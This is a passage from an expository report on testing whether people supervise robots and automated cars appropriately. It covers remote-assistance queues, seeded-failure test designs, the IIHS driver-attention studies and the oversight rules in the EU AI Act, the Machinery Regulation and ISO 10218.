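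Nobody could have predicted this from the queue in the table above, which is based on robots stopping independently. A power cut, a snowstorm or a faulty software update affects many robots at the same time. If all 21 robots in the earlier example stopped together, the last one would wait 10 minutes. A company that sets its staffing by an average day will therefore be short of agents on the days when the cars need them most.

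A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observes that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so agents might have needed to free particular cars first rather than help cars in the order they called.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about staffing, but the software's confirmation requests were also part of the problem. Waymo says it introduced them out of caution when its fleet was smaller. After the power cut, it began giving cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively. Missy Cummings of George Mason University told Insurance Journal that regulators need to control how companies use remote assistance (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During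 Crises*, 2025).

### Which interventions are worth their cost

An intervention prevents a failure only if the robot would have done the wrong thing without it and the person's answer is right. Otherwise it slows the robot down or makes matters worse.

In the kitchen experiment, KnowNo asked for help 67 times per 100 tasks and completed 25 more tasks than the robot that never asked, or about 2.7 requests for each extra success. The simpler method needed about 3.4. At 54 cents per request, the cost with 15 robots in the queue, each extra success with KnowNo would cost about $1.45. That is worth spending to keep a metal bowl out of a microwave, but not to keep an apple out of the wrong bin.

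Robotaxis may be at the other extreme. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its cars send requests even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority themselves before an agent replies. Those requests probably prevent very few failures. They do little harm on a quiet day, since the car keeps making its own decisions, but they fill the queue when agents are busy. If a 54-cent check changes what a robot does once in 1,000 times, each change costs $540. That is worth paying if the change might save a pedestrian, but not if it only saves a minute on the route.

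A remote agent's advice can also cause a failure. Markey's office cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that drove past a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. Every company had assured the senator that its software would ignore dangerous advice. If a car would be right 98% of the time and an agent watching video would be right 97% of the time, asking the agent makes the decision slower and slightly less accurate.

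Some interventions become unnecessary as the robot improves. Motional's letter reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 were about getting past unusual stationary obstacles, compared with about 6% now. These are shares of the total, so they don't show that its cars need help less often overall.

To find out which requests to drop, a designer can have the robot record what it would do before anyone answers, then compare that choice with the answer and, where possible, with what turned out to be right. If the robot's choice nearly always matches and a mistake would do little harm, the robot should stop asking. If a mistake could injure someone, a thousand matching answers are not enough, because by the rule of 3/n they show only that the robot is wrong less than about 0.3% of the time. The parcel operator could drop the arm's questions about smudged postcodes on that evidence,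 but a robotaxi company should not drop its cars' questions about school buses.

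## Testing whether people rely on the robot when they should

A designer can use a log of a robot's questions to decide which ones to drop, but not to tell whether the operator would catch a mistake the robot makes without asking. To find that out, testers have to know which actions will fail and watch what users do about them, but most studies of trust in robots measure something easier.

### Comparing the measures

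| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire after the task | The user's overall attitude | Changes during the task, and what the user would do |
| Live ratings, such as a button for "trust went down" | When trust rises and falls | What the user would do; pressing buttons also takes attention from the task |
| Bets on the robot | What the user expects, with something at stake | Whether the user would notice a failure as it happens |
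| Observed reliance | What the user does | Why they do it, and whether it was right, unless testers know what the robot would have done |

Questionnaire scores are hard to interpret without a reference point. *How Much Trust is Enough?* tried to supply one for the Human-Computer Trust Scale, which has nine items scored from 1 to 5. In online surveys, 711 people watched a video about police use of facial recognition and 227 watched one about paying by face. They filled in the scale and then picked one of seven phrases, from "I trust it completely" to "I completely do not trust it". The scores differed reliably between groups in both surveys only after the researchers merged the seven phrases into four groups.

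The researchers recommend treating complete trust as a possible sign of overtrust. It is a sensible reason to look further, but complete trust is a mistake only if the system isn't reliable enough to justify it, and the surveys didn't measure how well either system worked. Participants also judged the technology from a video, and the researchers acknowledge that it is uncertain how far such attitudes carry over into behaviour.

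A bet compares the robot's chance of success with known odds, but those odds may be the wrong reference point. When Violette and colleagues let people bet on either a robot arm or a coin toss, each person's choice showed only whether they thought the arm would succeed more than half the time. The parcel operator has to tell an arm that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. A tester could replace the coin toss with a draw that wins 98.7% of the time, because watching the arm is no longer worthwhile above that success rate, but people may find such odds hard to judge.

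### Keeping trust and reliance apart

Observed reliance is the most direct of these measures, but Benk and Sokol object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers also use it to judge whether trust is calibrated. In a typical experiment, researchers vary how good an AI system is and count how often people follow it.

A study like that can't detect an operator who knows exactly how often the arm drops plastic bags but leaves it to sort them anyway because the queue is long. To keep the two apart, a tester can record three things for each action: how likely the user thinks it is to succeed, whether the user relies on the robot, and whether the action would have succeeded. For plastic bags, which the arm sorts correctly 70% of the time and the operator should sort by hand, the first two could combine in four ways:

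| Operator's estimate | What the operator does | Trust | Reliance | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Sorts by hand | Calibrated | Appropriate | Nothing |
| 70% | Leaves it to the arm | Calibrated | Misuse | Workload, incentives or the effort of taking over |
| 99% | Leaves it to the arm | Too high | Misuse | The display or the training |
| 99% | Sorts by hand because the company requires it | Too high | Appropriate | The training, before anyone relaxes the rule |

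A count of reliance alone would put the two cases of misuse together, although a better display would probably help only one of them.

An estimated percentage is strictly a belief, not an attitude, but a tester can compare it with the robot arm's record, which isn't possible with a trust score of 5 out of 7. Asking for estimates could change the result, because someone who has just considered whether the arm will fail is likely to look more carefully. Testers can limit this effect by asking on only a few trials, and can check for it by comparing how people behave on those trials and on the others.

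Benk and Sokol also argue that calibration makes sense only when everyone can agree on what a correct output is. In their example, an AI system correctly tells a hiker which of two paths is shorter, but the hiker who takes it slips in a storm and is hurt. The hiker was right to trust the answer, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. Their paper is about AI that gives advice, and they accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems. Sorting parcels is one, since a parcel either reaches the right chute or doesn't. But if a home robot tidying a desk throws away an envelope with a phone number on the back, two testers could disagree about whether it failed. For tasks like this, testers should ask the user what counts as a failure before the trial and report disputed actions separately.

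### A test procedure

1. Set the target for each kind of action by comparing expected costs, so that everyone knows beforehand which actions users should leave to the robot.
2. Recruit people like the eventual users. Students can take over from an assistive arm faster than many of the people who will depend on it.
3. Give participants something to lose, and the other work they would normally have. For the parcel arm, testers could cut a bonus by $1 for each mistake that gets through and by 4 cents for each needless takeover. Someone with nothing to do but watch will catch more than a busy operator would.
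4. Let them practise until their takeovers settle into a pattern. In the first few minutes, a late takeover may mean only that they were looking for the button.
5. Plan the seeded failures, meaning the failures that testers introduce on purpose. Choose the kinds that happen in real use, put them in random order, and don't tell participants how many there will be. Someone else should be able to stop the robot before it hurts anyone.
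6. For every action, record whether the user relied on the robot and, if not, when they took over. A takeover that comes too late to prevent the failure counts as a miss.
7. Count misuse as a share of the failing actions and disuse as a share of the sound ones.
8. Test the alternative design in the same way, with new participants or with the order of the designs varied at random.

The robot may also fail on its own during the test. Testers should count those failures along with the ones they introduced deliberately. If a user took over from an action that wasn't set up to fail, testers should replay it in simulation to see how it would have ended.

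The failure rate is the hardest thing to make realistic. If the arm fails on one rigid box in 1,000, an experiment would need about 40,000 boxes to produce 40 failures. Making every fifth action fail cuts the number of boxes to 200 but keeps participants unusually alert. A partial remedy is to give each participant a long stretch without failures, followed by one failure. This requires many more participants, because each provides only one observation.

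### An example with 200 trials

Suppose testers compare two designs for the parcel arm, each in 200 trials with 40 planted failures. They assign a cost of 100 cents to each failure that no one stops and 4 cents to each needless takeover.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on sound actions | 152 of 160 (95%) | 144 of 160 (90%) |
| Relied on failing actions | 20 of 40 (50%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
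| Needless takeovers (disuse) | 8 | 16 |
| Missed failures (misuse) | 20 | 8 |
| Overall reliance | 86% | 76% |
| Cost of both errors, in cents | 2,032 | 864 |

The robot succeeds on 80% of its actions. Design A's users let half of the failures through, although their overall reliance rate of 86% looks well calibrated. Even a reliance rate that matches the success rate doesn't show that people rely on the robot when they should. Someone who relied on 80% of actions at random would let 32 failures through and take over 32 sound actions, at a cost of 3,328 cents.

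Design B's errors cost less than half as much as A's in the test, but that advantage depends on how often the robot fails. If neither group changed its habits and the arm failed only once in 1,000 boxes, A's errors would cost about 250 cents per 1,000 boxes and B's about 420, because needless takeovers would account for nearly all of the cost. B is cheaper only when more than about one action in 150 fails. Testers should therefore apply the two percentages to the failure rate they expect in real use, instead of adding up the costs from the test. They should also expect more misses than the test found, since people watch less closely when failures are rare. Where a failure could injure someone, B may be the right choice at any failure rate.

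Forty failures also leave a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 35% to 65% for A and about 10% to 35% for B. We can conclude that B's users miss fewer failures, but we can't estimate their miss rate precisely.

Even if users catch all 30 seeded failures in a test, their true miss rate could still be about 10%, by the rule of 3/n. Users who miss one failure in ten would catch all 30 about 4% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures without a miss.

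These calculations treat every failure as separate evidence, which is wrong if some people are much more careful than others. If ten people each saw four failures with Design B, the eight misses could all have come from two people who caught nothing. Training those two would then do more good than changing the display for everyone. Testers should report each person's results and, if the total number of failures is fixed, spread the failures over more people.

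### Testing after release

A test must last longer than an afternoon to show what people do once they are used to the robot. The best evidence of this behavior comes from three studies in which the IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab recorded people driving partially automated cars for about a month.

In the earliest study, ten people drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) reports that after a month with the system, they were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. IIHS published these corrected figures after finding errors in how the researchers had coded the video. The ratios come from only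 ten people and don't show how often the drivers did these things.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes the other two studies. One followed 29 people for four weeks in a 2017 Volvo S90, again with Pilot Assist. The car received two software updates during the project, the first improving lane centring and the second changing the attention reminders, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups by software version. All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than without it.

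The first two groups were more likely to be distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was about equally distracted in both halves, but for more than 30% of the time, so you couldn't have found this problem just by comparing the two halves. The study doesn't show whether the new reminders prevented a decline in attention, because after the second group the researchers began to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways. Ian Reagan, who led the study, said they couldn't tie the differences to the software.

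In the last study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3. The car's Autopilot system checked for attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel. If it sensed none for a short time, it showed a reminder, which the driver could dismiss by nudging the wheel. A driver who didn't respond got escalating alarms, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

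In just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. Only 72 escalated, and 16 of these ended in a lockout. One driver had 12 of the lockouts. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations fell by 64%.

The video showed drivers increasingly looking away from the road, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel around the reminders. They had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. A company that counted only escalations would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. The reminders were also an unreliable sign of inattention, because about half appeared when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

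The percentages are rough because they come from 14 people with no comparison group. The Tesla and Volvo studies also measured attention, not whether drivers relied on the automation when it was failing, so they can't show how many failures the drivers would have missed. They do show that habits change within weeks and that people adapt to whatever the machine checks. For cars, misuse is the error to worry about, because the IIHS finds no evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, and a driver who leaves it off therefore loses mainly convenience.

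Where failures are harmless, a company can keep deliberately causing them after release. The parcel arm could send one marked parcel in 500 to the wrong chute, with a scanner at the bottom to catch any that the operator missed. Operators who each supervise 2,000 parcels a day would get four of these daily, or 30 in less than two working weeks, so the company would soon notice if their attention fell. The company should tell operators that it does this and which mistakes were deliberate, so that they don't come to think the arm is less reliable than it is. Doing the same with cars on public roads would be unsafe, so carmakers have to bring experienced owners back to a simulator or test track, ideally after every major software update.

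### What the rules ask for

The main European rules for robots require that people be able to supervise them, but none of the requirements described here includes a test of whether people rely on a robot when they should.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, comes closest in its wording. Its rule on human oversight, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override them and stop them. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

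Awareness is a weak requirement, because a driver can know about automation bias and still look at a phone. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how hard the duty is to enforce and argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A seeded-failure test would be better evidence of effective oversight than a warning in the manual, but Article 14 doesn't require one.

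The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, only one standard for high-risk systems had been published, and it covered quality management. A later standard could still specify how to test human oversight.

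Under the same amendment, Article 14 no longer applies directly to machinery, which includes industrial robots. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body, notes that the effect will depend on what those additions contain.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, and some of its existing requirements already bear on reliance:

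- Manufacturers must minimise strain on operators, taking into account the need to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration".
- Where relevant, a machine that learns and works at varying levels of autonomy must communicate what it is going to do, and why, in a way that operators can understand.
- Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a supervisory function that gives a remote supervisor a complete and accurate view of it and alerts them when they need to intervene. The supervisor may only stop it, start it or move it to a safe position, and the machine must not run while the function is off.

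These requirements cover control and observability, and a manufacturer could meet the last one with an alert that supervisors see and ignore. But the regulation also requires a risk assessment that covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside the instructions that results from predictable human behaviour. An operator who stops watching the arm after a month, against the instructions, seems to fit that definition. A manufacturer could use a seeded-failure test to estimate the risk, though the regulation doesn't prescribe that method.

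ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. According to the American National Standards Institute, the main changes to its first part, which covers the robots themselves, include requirements for operating modes, cybersecurity and collaborative use, and a method for measuring the maximum force of some robots. That method tests the robot, not the person working beside it. The standard (ISO's *Robotics*, 2025) also excludes medical and healthcare robots, aids for people with disabilities, consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, which leaves out many of the robots whose users have had no training.

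Some of the most detailed published tests of a safeguard against misuse are in a voluntary rating scheme for cars, IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024). Testers stage lapses by the driver rather than failures by the car. They cover the driver-monitoring camera, drape cheesecloth over their own faces, hang a weight on the steering wheel, or keep their heads up while looking down at the wheel, then record whether the car detects the lapse. The criteria also favour cooperative steering and systems that cannot run while automatic emergency braking is off.

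The testers run almost every test three times. Three passes out of three would be very weak evidence about a person, since someone who fails more than half the time could still pass all three by luck, but it is better evidence about software, which usually responds the same way to the same input. However, the testers follow a script, while the Tesla drivers had a month to learn how the reminders worked. A carmaker would have to test a safeguard with experienced owners to find out whether it still works on people who know its timing.
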